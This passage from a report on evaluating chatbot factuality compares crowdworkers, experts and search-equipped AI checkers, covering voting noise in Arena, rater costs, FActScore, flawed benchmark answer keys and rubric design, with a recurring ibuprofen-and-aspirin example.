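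Surge AI replies that people visit for free access to expensive models and vote only because they have to. Chou and colleagues found a pattern that gives this some support. Users asked more homework, coding and diagram questions when they chose a specific model to chat with, and made more requests for captions, jokes and stories in the anonymous contests. The researchers suspect that people with practical tasks go straight to a leading model because it is free. If so, the votes come disproportionately from people who are playing, and whose questions contain fewer facts to check.

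People can care about a question without checking the answer. For example, a person with a headache cares a great deal whether ibuprofen is safe, but may still trust a confident answer.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how much careless voters could distort the Arena ranking. They replaced some of 55,000 published votes on 64 models with random ones and recalculated the ranking. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13B rose from 39th to 34th and Mistral-7B fell from 36th to 41st, while a third model stayed at 21st.

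Llama-2-13B had dropped two places when only 5% of votes were random, so the movement has no consistent direction and looks like noise in a small dataset. The 55,000 votes give about 1,700 contests per model, compared with an average of about 43,000 in Arena's text ranking in November 2026.

With enough votes, random voting flattens a ranking but shouldn't reorder it. If a share r of voters choose at random and the rest prefer the stronger model with probability p, its expected share of the vote is:

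(1 − r) × p + r/2

Suppose attentive voters prefer one model 54% of the time. If one voter in ten guesses at random, that model's share falls to 53.6%, and it still wins. If that tenth of voters instead always pick the longer answer, and the weaker model always writes more, the stronger model's share falls to 0.9 × 54%, or 48.6%, and it loses. Surge AI's argument therefore depends on careless voters erring in the same direction. The evidence on length and formatting suggests that many do, and Arena's style correction adjusts only for the features it measures.

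The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much careless voting there might be. In Chiang and colleagues' contests, experts favoured GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2 about 88% of the time, and voters did so 81% of the time. Random votes alone could explain that difference if they made up 18% of the total. In the GPT-3.5 contests, they would have to make up 27%. Both samples are small, and voters who paid attention but missed factual errors could produce the same gap. Zhao and colleagues say nobody has studied how typical visitors behave, so the real share of careless votes is unknown.

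Arena can't simply remove careless votes, because they look like votes on close calls. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science undergraduates to assess essays on open questions such as how to improve the education system. The students were keen and had clear criteria and unlimited time. Their agreement, corrected for chance, still never exceeded 0.27 on any criterion for any pair of models, and sometimes fell below zero. A filter that removed everyone who disagreed with the majority would have excluded conscientious people.

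The researchers think it is more promising to look at all of one user's votes together. Two careful people may differ over a particular essay, but across dozens of contests they should mostly favour the same models, while someone clicking at random will favour none. This would help catch random voters, but not someone who consistently rewards bullet points, since many others do too.

### What a careful rating costs

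Paid raters can also be quick. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 professional annotators averaged 56 to 57 seconds per judgement when choosing the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot replies. These times excluded pauses of more than 30 seconds, so they would probably have missed much of any time spent on a search engine, but raters were not asked to use one.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), raters read a difficult question, a source document and two long answers, then chose the better answer. This took an average of 419 seconds, or about seven minutes.

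More time doesn't guarantee a better judgement. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write legal documents at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers judged them, sometimes by comparing two documents directly and sometimes by scoring a single document against a detailed rubric. The comparisons took a median of 1.9 minutes and the rubric scores 4.7, but the comparisons matched the intended order 67% of the time, against 54% for the rubric scores. Guessing would give 50%.

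Two of the researchers work for companies with an interest in legal AI or data labelling, Harvey and Snorkel AI, though the result doesn't obviously favour either. The result concerns general quality, which experienced lawyers can often sense without being able to say exactly what makes the work good or bad. To detect an invented court case, however, a lawyer usually has to look it up.

| Study | Task | Time per judgement |
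|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Compare two short replies | just under 1 minute |
| Yang and colleagues | Compare two legal documents | 1.9 minutes (median) |
| Chiang and colleagues | Compare two answers and search for facts | 3 to 5 minutes |
| Yang and colleagues | Score a legal document against a rubric | 4.7 minutes (median) |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Read a source document and compare two long answers | 7 minutes |

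None of these allows time to check every claim in a long answer. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, which is about the average Arena found for models with web search. Seven of them take two minutes each to check, because the first search result is enough to confirm or refute them. The other three take ten minutes each, because the rater has to find and read a paper or an official document. Checking all ten takes 44 minutes.

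Checking that answer costs $11 at $15 an hour, the median pay that AWU-CWA and TechEquity found among American data workers, and $62 at the $85 an hour that Mercor's experts averaged. Yang and colleagues valued their lawyers' time at $125 an hour for those who came through Snorkel AI and $1,000 for those from partner law firms, which would bring the cost to $92 or $733. These figures cover one rater's pay and exclude the vendor's margin.

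Comparing two such answers takes 88 minutes, so for the price of one careful comparison a developer could buy more than 90 ratings at the speed He and colleagues recorded. That is worth doing if the quick raters' mistakes are random, but on the ibuprofen question 90 quick ratings would probably just confirm that the wrong answer is better written.

A rater comparing two answers can often save time by checking only the claims that might change the choice. The two ibuprofen answers disagree about one thing that matters, and settling it takes perhaps ten minutes. For a preference label, this gives much of the benefit of a full check in a fraction of the time, provided the rater recognises which claim matters. It doesn't work for factuality labels, which need a verdict on every claim.

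### Designs that encourage care

A developer can build some of the checking into the task. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking voters to explain their choices, which might make careless voters think harder or decide not to vote. The extra time depends on how they explain. CH-Wang and colleagues had raters mark the passages they liked and disliked, tick reasons for each and briefly explain their final choice. This took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than choosing alone, presumably because the raters had to work out most of these reasons anyway. In a study by He and colleagues, raters watched a replay of their own work and talked through their thinking, which took about five times as long as the original judgement.

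Raters can give a reason for their choice without considering whether the facts are right. A rater who chose the wrong ibuprofen answer could honestly explain that it was "clearer and better organised". A form that asks raters to name the claim they checked and say what they found would be harder to fill in after a skim.

When raters mark passages, a developer can at least see where they found a problem. CH-Wang and colleagues' raters marked about five disliked passages per answer, but different raters almost never marked exactly the same ones. The researchers point out that raters weren't asked to mark every fault, so they might have agreed with each other's marks if asked. An unmarked passage therefore can't count as verified, and a fact-checking form would need a separate verdict for every claim, with "not checked" as an option.

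De Langis and colleagues propose asking raters about the later parts of each answer to stop them from giving up halfway. These questions would show that a rater had read the last paragraph, but not that they had checked any of its claims.

Requiring a source for each verdict comes closest to requiring the check itself, because the rater has to find a page before submitting. Skywork's rule that raters use a search engine worked similarly. Raters can still cheat by pasting the first plausible link, just as the model in the dopamine example cited real papers that had nothing to do with its claims. A reviewer therefore has to open some of the links, which would be quicker if raters also quoted the sentence that supports their verdict.

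These studies measured time, agreement or how much people liked the resulting model. They didn't test which design helps raters catch more false claims. A developer could find out by planting known errors in a set of answers, assigning raters at random to different forms, and comparing how many errors each group catches per paid hour.

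## What expert raters add to fact-checking

Requiring raters to cite a source can make them open a page, but they still have to know whether it is the right page. This is one reason developers pay more for experts. "Expertise", however, can mean a credential (a degree, licence or job title), subject knowledge (what a person knows about the question at hand) or checking skill. Checking skill is the ability to trace a claim to a reliable source and to notice when that source is out of date or covers a slightly different case.

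A rater can have a credential, knowledge of the subject or skill at finding sources without having the other two. A pharmacist who has spent twenty years preparing chemotherapy has a licence but may not know the current advice on aspirin for heart patients. Someone who has taken aspirin for ten years may know that advice well without any qualification. A newspaper fact-checker may know nothing about these drugs and still find the guideline in ten minutes. Credentials are the easiest of the three to verify, so a buyer who needs knowledge may end up paying for a licensed rater who lacks it.

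Self-declared expertise can be even less useful. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked people to decide whether "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, one specific person or nobody in particular. Forty-one crowdworkers on Prolific who had listed expertise in "English language" were right 68.5% of the time, and 25 who hadn't were right 69.0% of the time. Hartmann suspects the platform's label didn't make clear that it meant linguistics. Seven local students, recruited for their strong results in linguistics classes, averaged 80.8%, and one got the highest score of all the participants (95.7%). With so few students, their lead over the crowdworkers wasn't statistically significant, but it fits the common-sense view that past performance on similar work is a better guide than self-declared expertise.

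### Checking one short answer

Suppose the person who takes low-dose aspirin for their heart gets this reply about ibuprofen: "Ibuprofen is a great choice for a headache, and you can buy it without a prescription. It can block aspirin's effect on your platelets, so take it at least half an hour after your aspirin. US guidelines recommend that people in their fifties with a raised risk of heart disease start taking aspirin every day."

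A rater first splits the reply into claims that can each be true or false on their own, then sets aside any opinions. The rater looks for a source on each remaining claim and judges whether it supports the claim. Finally, the rater weighs how much each mistake would matter to the patient and records anything still uncertain.

| Part of the reply | What a careful layperson might record | What a pharmacist might add |
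|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen is a great choice | Opinion, so not checked | Implies that it suits this patient, which is doubtful |
| No prescription needed | True | True, but no evidence that it is safe with aspirin |
| It can block aspirin's effect on platelets | True | True |
| Waiting half an hour after aspirin avoids this | True | True for a single dose with ordinary aspirin, but not established for coated tablets |
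| Guidelines recommend starting daily aspirin | True, if the search leads to advice from 2016 | Out of date since 2022 |
| No mention of ibuprofen's own risks | Nothing to check | Ibuprofen can itself raise the risk of a heart attack |

A careful layperson can do most of this. Splitting the reply takes only patience, and the US Food and Drug Administration's advice on the two drugs is easy to find. The guideline is outdated because in 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force replaced its recommendation for people in their fifties with advice to decide case by case. A layperson could catch this by looking for a newer version, though many people would stop at an official page that matched the claim word for word.

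The pharmacist's biggest contribution is the last row of the table, because nothing in the reply would prompt a layperson to look up whether ibuprofen is bad for the heart. The half-hour rule is also hard to judge without some background, because it is true as written and the agency's page supports it. But many heart patients take coated aspirin, and the rater has to know this to see that the rule may not apply.

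The reply's only false claim, the outdated guideline, hardly matters to someone who already takes aspirin on a doctor's advice, but the omission matters a great deal. For the half-hour rule, the most useful verdict is "supported for ordinary aspirin, type of aspirin unknown", which a rater could not record on a form with only "true" and "false" boxes.

Even a diligent search can lead to the wrong verdict. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), a forum post about an audit by the company FutureHouse, includes a question about how long a single-dose glass ampoule remains usable after opening in a sterile environment. The official answer was one hour, based on the American standard for sterile medicines. FutureHouse's reviewers read the standard and concluded that the one-hour limit applied to vials, and that staff should use an ampoule immediately. An independent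 expert agreed. The reviewers also found a likely source of the confusion, a slide on the California pharmacy board's website that could easily suggest a one-hour limit. A layperson who found that slide would have had an official source for the wrong answer.

### FActScore and claim-by-claim scoring

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned claim-by-claim checking into a widely used score. They had three systems write short biographies of 183 people. Freelancers split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, starting from a draft list that a language model had made. Other freelancers then compared each statement with the English Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score for an answer is:

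FActScore = number of supported statements / total number of statements

A system's score is the average over the questions it answers. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

Scoring whole sentences would have hidden much of this, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported statements. Accuracy also fell towards the end of the biographies. Raters may miss these later mistakes, because de Langis and colleagues found that raters skip more words as they go on.

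The freelancers earned $15 to $25 an hour, and checking one biography cost about $4. When two of them labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of statements, depending on the system that wrote them. They needed no special knowledge of the people in the biographies because Min and colleagues had chosen a task with mostly specific, undisputed facts and a single reference work, Wikipedia, to check them against. But they still needed skill at checking. The researchers re-examined 30 of PerplexityAI's statements that the freelancers had marked unsupported and found that three of the labels were mistakes, typically because the information was on a page other than the person's own. For example, one man's Wikipedia page didn't mention that he had worked for a certain newspaper, but the newspaper's page did.

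The score rests on three assumptions: that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a statement, that every statement matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, keeps all three. Any of them can be false for medical advice. Three of the ibuprofen reply's four checkable claims are supported, so it would score 75%. The outdated guideline lowers the score even though it is harmless, while leaving out the risk to the heart has no effect on it.

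Min and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't measure omissions. Their example is a biography of Mary I of England that gets its facts right but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. An attentive layperson might notice that gap, because the story doesn't make sense without the explanation. A layperson would probably be less likely to notice the missing warning in the ibuprofen reply, because the reply makes sense without it.

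### Crowdworkers and experts on the same answers

Wu and Aji had crowdworkers and experts compare deliberately flawed answers, and calculated separate Elo ratings from each group's choices. On this scale, which comes from chess, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

| Answer | Crowdworkers' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| Long, one minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
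| Long, several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Long, several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Short and correct | 970 | 1029 |

The crowdworkers rated a long answer (about 100 words) with several major errors above a short correct one (about 50 words), by a margin that implies the long answer would win about 58% of direct comparisons. The experts rated the short correct answer higher, by a margin that implies it would win about 69% of the time.

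When Wu and Aji asked about accuracy alone, the gap between experts and crowdworkers was even clearer. Experts rated short correct answers at 1040 and short answers with major errors at 787. Crowdworkers rated them at 963 and 955, so their preference between the two was close to chance.

The experts, however, were 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, not subject specialists, and Wu and Aji had chosen questions that the general public could judge. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Rejecting that takes attention more than medical knowledge, so the experts may simply have been more careful. The crowdworkers also had strong records, with over 5,000 completed tasks each and approval rates of at least 99%.

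The experts also judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs, so each of the study's twelve kinds of answer appeared in about 33 expert comparisons. With so few comparisons, the rating for any one kind could easily be off by dozens of points. The steady fall in the experts' ratings as the errors got worse is more convincing than any one gap between ratings.

A study of emotional support had better-qualified experts but didn't involve facts. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, used 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. Three experts and a larger group of crowdworkers answered 21 questions about the quality of the support. The median agreement between experts, on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.58. Between the experts and the crowdworkers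 it was 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20, but its table of results supports the higher figure.)

The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw the same response as validating or understanding. If the experts are right, the crowdworkers made a systematic error, and averaging several of their ratings didn't remove it. An hour of training didn't bring one group of crowdworkers up to the experts' level. Kumar and colleagues suggest that untrained raters give people credit for meaning well.

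### Questions that a search cannot settle

The best evidence on subject knowledge comes from GPQA, a test of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions to be "Google-proof", meaning hard to answer by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, despite spending more than 30 minutes per question with free use of the web. Specialists who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the field got 65%.

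Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25%. Someone who knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 34%, and someone who knew 53% would score about 65%. On these questions, time and a search engine were a poor substitute for knowing the subject. The test exaggerates the gap for everyday claims, though, because its writers tried to make the questions hard to answer by searching. Answering a hard question may also be more difficult than checking an answer that comes with sources.

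In a post on an NYU website, one of GPQA's creators says the team read the comments of specialists who had disagreed with a question's writer. In 25% of the disagreements, the specialists acknowledged or described their own error. Counting those cases as agreement raises the specialists' score from 65% to 74% (0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35). For the remaining 26% of answers, either the specialist made a mistake without realising it or the question was faulty.

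GPQA Diamond is a stricter set of 198 questions. Each question needed correct answers from both specialists, or a correct answer from one and a clear mistake by the other. This doesn't guarantee a correct answer key, since a specialist can pick the expected option for the wrong reason. A specialist pointed out incorrect wording in one quantum physics question, but the error remained because the team revised questions only once, after the first specialist's review.

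GPQA cost about $120,000, with experts earning nearly $100 an hour on average. Each question took about 30 minutes to write, 30 minutes for two specialists to check and an hour for three outsiders to attempt. The best models now score about 95% on GPQA Diamond, and Vals AI has retired the test (*GPQA Diamond*, 2026), but it remains useful as evidence about people. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which looked for wrong answers across many tests, treated GPQA's answers as correct because non-experts couldn't reliably judge them. A buyer without specialists on staff likewise can't reliably judge expert labels from a vendor.

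### How often physicians agree

According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 scoring criteria for 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical answers. Some of them also judged whether answers met individual criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements on 29,511 cases and found that at least one physician disagreed with the others in 22.5% of the cases.

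The physicians agreed on the other 77.5% of cases, but two of them would agree on about 65% by chance, because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore roughly 0.36 if every case is treated as having two judges, as 94% did.

Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians account for little of it. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Some of that 81.8% may come from physicians judging inconsistently, but no physician judged the same case twice, so the amount can't be measured from this data.

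The most useful finding concerns the causes of uncertainty. A separate panel of physicians had sorted many of the conversations by whether they lacked information, involved a real medical uncertainty or were clear:

| Type of conversation | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |

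Physicians disagreed about twice as often when the conversation left out information, but no more than usual when there was no firm medical answer, perhaps because they could agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty. In the ibuprofen case, two pharmacists might disagree about the half-hour rule because one assumes ordinary aspirin and the other coated tablets. Telling them which type of aspirin it is would be cheaper than hiring a third pharmacist. Supplying such details wouldn't end most disagreements, however, since missing information and the other labels together explained only about 3% of the variation.

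Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more when judging cases in their own specialty. They had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they judged, and they warn that the test could have missed a real effect. Most of the criteria were about what a good answer should do, such as when to send someone to a doctor, so agreement on plain medical facts could well be higher.

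### When the expert's answer is wrong

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that subject experts wrote to test leading AI models. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 percentage points. Scale AI, one of the exam's developers, reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with the official answer about 18% of the time. The figure rose to 25% when it included every question where at least one expert disagreed. Both organisations have a stake in the results, FutureHouse because it has products to promote and Scale AI because it helped develop the exam, but even 18% is high for an answer key.

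*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found a similar result in physics. It closely reviewed 99 questions that required several steps of reasoning and found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible answers.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit, came from Alibaba. The team combined reviews by outside experts, repeated attempts by language models and a final decision by in-house experts. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 marked as uncertain. Some revisions fixed notation or a faulty explanation, so the 27% of questions accepted unchanged isn't the share whose answers were right. After the team fixed questions whose wording or answer was wrong, models' scores on those questions rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. Alibaba's own Qwen models were among those tested, though models from competing companies gained about as much.

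The review process explains some of the errors. Reviewers had credentials and presumably the relevant knowledge, but they didn't have to verify a question's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

The selection rule raised the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Writers had to submit questions that leading models got wrong, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the key is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of draft questions have wrong keys and that models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly. Of every 100 drafts, the rule would keep 19 sound questions (20% of 95) and all five faulty ones, so selection alone would raise the share of wrong keys from 5% to 21%.

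FutureHouse blamed this incentive for trick questions that confused even the people who wrote them. One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The answer given was oganesson, an element of which scientists have made only a few atoms. FutureHouse's reviewers pointed out that oganesson may not be a gas or behave like a noble gas, and that published lists of Earth's noble gases omit it.

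If a vendor used questions like these as gold questions and 18% of the keys were wrong, a rater who got everything right would score only 82%. A second expert should therefore check each key independently. Statistics can help experts find faulty questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used patterns in models' right and wrong answers to flag suspicious questions. An expert who reviewed the flagged questions found 16 invalid ones that an earlier manual revision had missed.

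### Putting expert knowledge into rubrics

An expert who writes a rubric can guide the scoring of every later answer to the same question, whereas marking one answer produces only one label. A rubric can also correct two weaknesses of FActScore, because the expert can list information that an answer should include and give some points more weight than others.

In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), clinicians gave each criterion a weight from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), with a justification and, where appropriate, a guideline as its source. A pharmacist using that scale for the ibuprofen question might give 5 points for explaining the effect on platelets, 5 for warning about ibuprofen's own risk to the heart, 4 for asking which kind of aspirin the person takes and 2 for sending them to a pharmacist. The reply that scored 75% on claims would get 5 points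 out of 16, or 31%.

A second clinician then reviewed each rubric for medical soundness, weights and missing criteria. After the first clinician scored the models' answers, three language models scored them too. If at least two of these models gave a different verdict from the clinician's, the clinician reviewed it and made the final decision. This catches slips, but not mistakes that the clinician and the models share. The project also kept only tasks on which leading models averaged below 60%, so it risks keeping tasks with faulty rubrics, just as Humanity's Last Exam kept questions with faulty answer keys.

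For *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts voted separately on every proposed criterion, and each criterion needed at least two votes to be kept. Voting removes one person's odd preferences, but it could also remove a warning that only one of the three knew was important. The experts' written comments, which the researchers used only to refine the remaining criteria, might contain such warnings.

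Experts don't always write usable rubrics. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) lists common faults, including overlapping criteria that penalise one mistake twice, ambiguous wording, and facts that the writer leaves out. For example, the criterion "Gives the correct gap between the two drugs" is clear to a pharmacist but useless to a judge who doesn't know the gap. Rewording the rubric may not be enough on its own to fix such problems. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics made AI judges agree more with one another but didn't make them agree more with people.

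The quality of a rubric can greatly affect how accurately people judge answers. In *RubricBench* (2026), people comparing pairs of answers chose correctly 92.0% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61.0% of the time with rubrics from Google's Gemini. Guessing would give 50%. This is stronger evidence for having humans write rubrics than for having subject experts write them, because the comparison wasn't between specialists and other people. Chen and colleagues say expert-written rubrics are prohibitively expensive, and see this as the reason developers turn to automated ones.

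### When an expert is worth the money

In the earlier example, checking an answer with ten claims took 44 minutes, which cost $11 at a layperson's rate of $15 an hour or $62 at an expert's rate of $85. A buyer could instead have a careful layperson do the whole check and save the sources, then pay an expert for ten minutes to read the answer, look through the sources and note anything missing, for about $25 in total. The expert would focus on the omissions and true but misleading statements that laypeople tend to miss, though this may take longer if the sources are poor.

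Whether the extra $14 is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error could do. If the expert finds a serious problem in one answer out of 20, finding each one costs about $280. That is little to pay to catch an error in advice about combining medicines, particularly if the label will influence thousands of later answers, but it is a lot to pay to catch a wrong closing time in a holiday plan.

Expert labels can also help more when the task is harder. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) trained models on labels for German restaurant reviews. When the task was to say which aspect a sentence praised or criticised, their best model scored 86.4 with an expert's labels and 85.6 with crowdworkers' labels. When raters also had to mark the exact words that named the aspect, the scores were 71.5 and 65.5. The expert was a doctoral student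 experienced in this kind of labelling, so the advantage came from skill at the task, not knowledge of restaurants. The people who wrote the answer key had similar experience, which may have favoured the expert's labels.

The case for using specialists to check facts is strongest when their field has a settled answer that outsiders struggle to find, as with the ampoule. None of these studies compared specialists with careful laypeople on the same claims and with the same amount of time, so the size of the specialists' advantage in ordinary fact-checking is still unknown.

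Specialists are less useful for settling questions on which experts in their field disagree. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), rubrics based on knowledge of the field made AI judges agree more about educational and academic writing but slightly less about literature. Human raters may well show the same pattern. Kumar and colleagues found that even their experts agreed poorly on vague questions, such as whether a reply showed understanding. The people seeking support had also answered some of the questions, and on most of these the crowdworkers' ratings matched theirs better than the experts' did, although the crowdworkers and the people seeking support may simply both have been generous.

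If two pharmacists disagree about the ibuprofen reply, the buyer should first ask whether they assumed the same kind of aspirin. If they did, a third vote would produce a majority, but the majority could still be wrong. It would be more honest to record the split and each pharmacist's reason in the label, which a developer could then use to train a model to express doubt.

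## Fact-checking with AI assistance and by AI alone

Fact-checkers spend much of their time on tasks such as splitting an answer into claims, finding sources and copying out the relevant sentences. A language model with a search engine can do these tasks quickly, and it can also judge the claims. A developer that wants the ibuprofen reply checked therefore has three broad options, which differ in who judges the claims.

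In AI-assisted checking, the model carries out the early steps of a manual check, and a human rater reads what it found, searches further if necessary and records the final verdict. The developer chooses how much the rater sees. One version shows only the pages and quotations that the model found, and another adds the model's reasoning and verdict. A rater who secretly pastes in a chatbot's answer is also using AI assistance, but the buyer of the labels doesn't know this and can't take it into account.

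In audited checking, the model gives the verdicts and people review some of them. Reviewing a random sample shows how often the model is wrong. If reviewers find 48 mistakes in 400 verdicts, the error rate is about 12%, give or take three percentage points. The developer can instead send people the claims on which the model has the lowest confidence. That should find more mistakes per hour of review, but it doesn't show how many remain in the verdicts nobody reviewed.

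In automatic checking, a model searches, judges the claim and labels it, and no person reviews the label. Arena scores claims this way for its factuality ranking. People still have to supply the correct answers used to test whether the checker works.

### SAFE and the claim to beat crowdworkers

The first prominent case for automatic checking came from Google DeepMind in March 2024. In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which uses a language model to check a long answer in four steps:

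1. Split the answer into individual facts.
2. Rewrite each fact so that it makes sense on its own. "It can block this effect" becomes "Ibuprofen can block aspirin's effect on platelets".
3. Drop facts that have nothing to do with the question.
4. Search Google for each remaining fact and decide whether the results support it.

The researchers ran SAFE on about 16,000 facts that Min and colleagues' freelancers had labelled for FActScore. SAFE gave the same verdict on 72% of them. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and sided with SAFE in 76. If that held for all the disagreements, SAFE was right and the freelancers wrong on about 21% of the facts (0.28 × 0.76), while the freelancers were right and SAFE wrong on at most 7%. Checking an answer cost under 20 cents with SAFE, compared with about $4 by hand.

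The baseline was weak, though, because the freelancers had to judge each fact against Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers who settled the disagreements could search the whole web. If a freelancer correctly found no support in Wikipedia, the researchers could still side with SAFE because another website confirmed the fact. An early version of the paper called SAFE's performance "superhuman", but the experiment compared it only with crowdworkers restricted to Wikipedia.

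In later studies, which gave people a fairer chance, models with search still did better than ordinary raters. How much better depends a good deal on the conditions the researchers set for both the people and the models.

### How much the search adds

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, adapted SAFE to choose between two answers. They had a model write pairs of long factual answers and planted errors in one answer of each pair, so they knew which was more accurate. They tested three non-experts and judges built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with and without web search.

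| Judge | Chose the more accurate answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt, with search | 81% |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt, with search | 80% |
| People, leaving out ties | 77% |

Of the 18-percentage-point difference between the first and third rows, 15 points were available without any search. The simple prompt asked which text was better, while the detailed one gave longer instructions and told the model to write its own answer before comparing the two texts. The researchers also extracted the verdict from the model's output in a different way. Writing an answer first may help because the model can then compare the texts with that answer instead of judging them by how well they read.

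The people's 77% slightly overstates their accuracy, because it leaves out the 18% of pairs they called a tie. A rater who called a tie had either missed the planted errors or thought they didn't matter. If each tie counts as half correct, the people score about 72%, which is better than GPT-4o with the simple prompt and worse than GPT-4o with the detailed one. Changing a paragraph of instructions can therefore make the same model look better or worse than the same people.

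Adding tools cut the judges' accuracy by up to nine points on simple coding tasks that they already handled well. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 of the system's failures. In nine, it had chosen the wrong tool, for example checking facts when the right choice was to refuse a dangerous request. In 18, it was wrong both with and without tools.

### Combining people and models

For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues measured how often four ways of labelling preferences matched labels that human raters had already verified. The first column below covers objective preferences, where the right choice was uncontroversial, usually because it depended on facts, mathematics or code. The second covers subjective preferences, where reasonable people might disagree.

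| Method | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI and people together | 87% | 77% |
| AI and people together, with similar examples | 93% | 84% |

In the last method, the system finds up to eight pairs that resemble the new one and already have human labels, and shows them to the models as examples. Several models then judge the new pair more than once, and the system combines their verdicts. The human labels on the examples influence the new label, even though no person looks at the new pair. For subjective preferences, involving people as well as AI raised agreement from 63% to 77%, and the examples then raised it to 84%.

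These percentages measure agreement with the verified labels rather than accuracy, and the comparison favours the combined methods. The raters who made the verified labels could consult chatbots, and for many objective pairs a model had marked each answer correct or incorrect before the rater saw it. People without AI tools therefore had to match labels that AI had helped to make. The examples also came from the same pool of verified labels, which would have helped the models reproduce patterns in those labels.

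A separate experiment avoids some of this circularity because it tested the labels by training reward models on them. The starting model averaged 71.0 across a set of benchmarks. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised that average by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when people also had model-drafted notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points with the full protocol, which included search engines and chatbots. In a related test, labels that models produced without human examples added only 0.1 points. The people's work seems to have been essential, but it improved the reward models much more when they had tools.

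Even this protocol didn't allow for long fact-checks. Raters took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair, and each label cost between 10 and 70 cents.

### Finding mistakes in existing labels

Models can also check labels that people have already made. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had four language models relabel 640 examples from four public datasets. The task was to judge whether a short text is consistent with a source passage, which takes careful reading but no searching. Whenever the models' combined verdict differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing the verdict or the label.

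Researchers found that between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. In one case, the passage described Hillary Clinton as the 2016 Democratic presidential nominee, but the statement "She is the nominee in 2016" had originally been labelled inconsistent with it.

The models also made many mistakes, and across the four datasets the researchers agreed with them in slightly fewer than half of the disagreements. But in disagreements where the models were more than 95% confident, the original label was wrong over two-thirds of the time. A developer could therefore have models check a large set of labels and pay experts to review only the disagreements where the models are most confident.

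Such a review finds only some of the errors. Nobody rechecked the examples where the models agreed with the original label, so any mistake they shared stayed in the data, and the true error rates may be higher. If raters preferred the polished ibuprofen answer and the model also rated it higher, the pair would not be sent to an expert.

Nahum and colleagues also hired crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk, deliberately with little screening, to label 400 of the examples. Three workers labelled each example, and their agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.07). When a developer reports that its model beats crowdworkers, the result may depend on how those workers were chosen.

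### When the rater sees the AI's verdict

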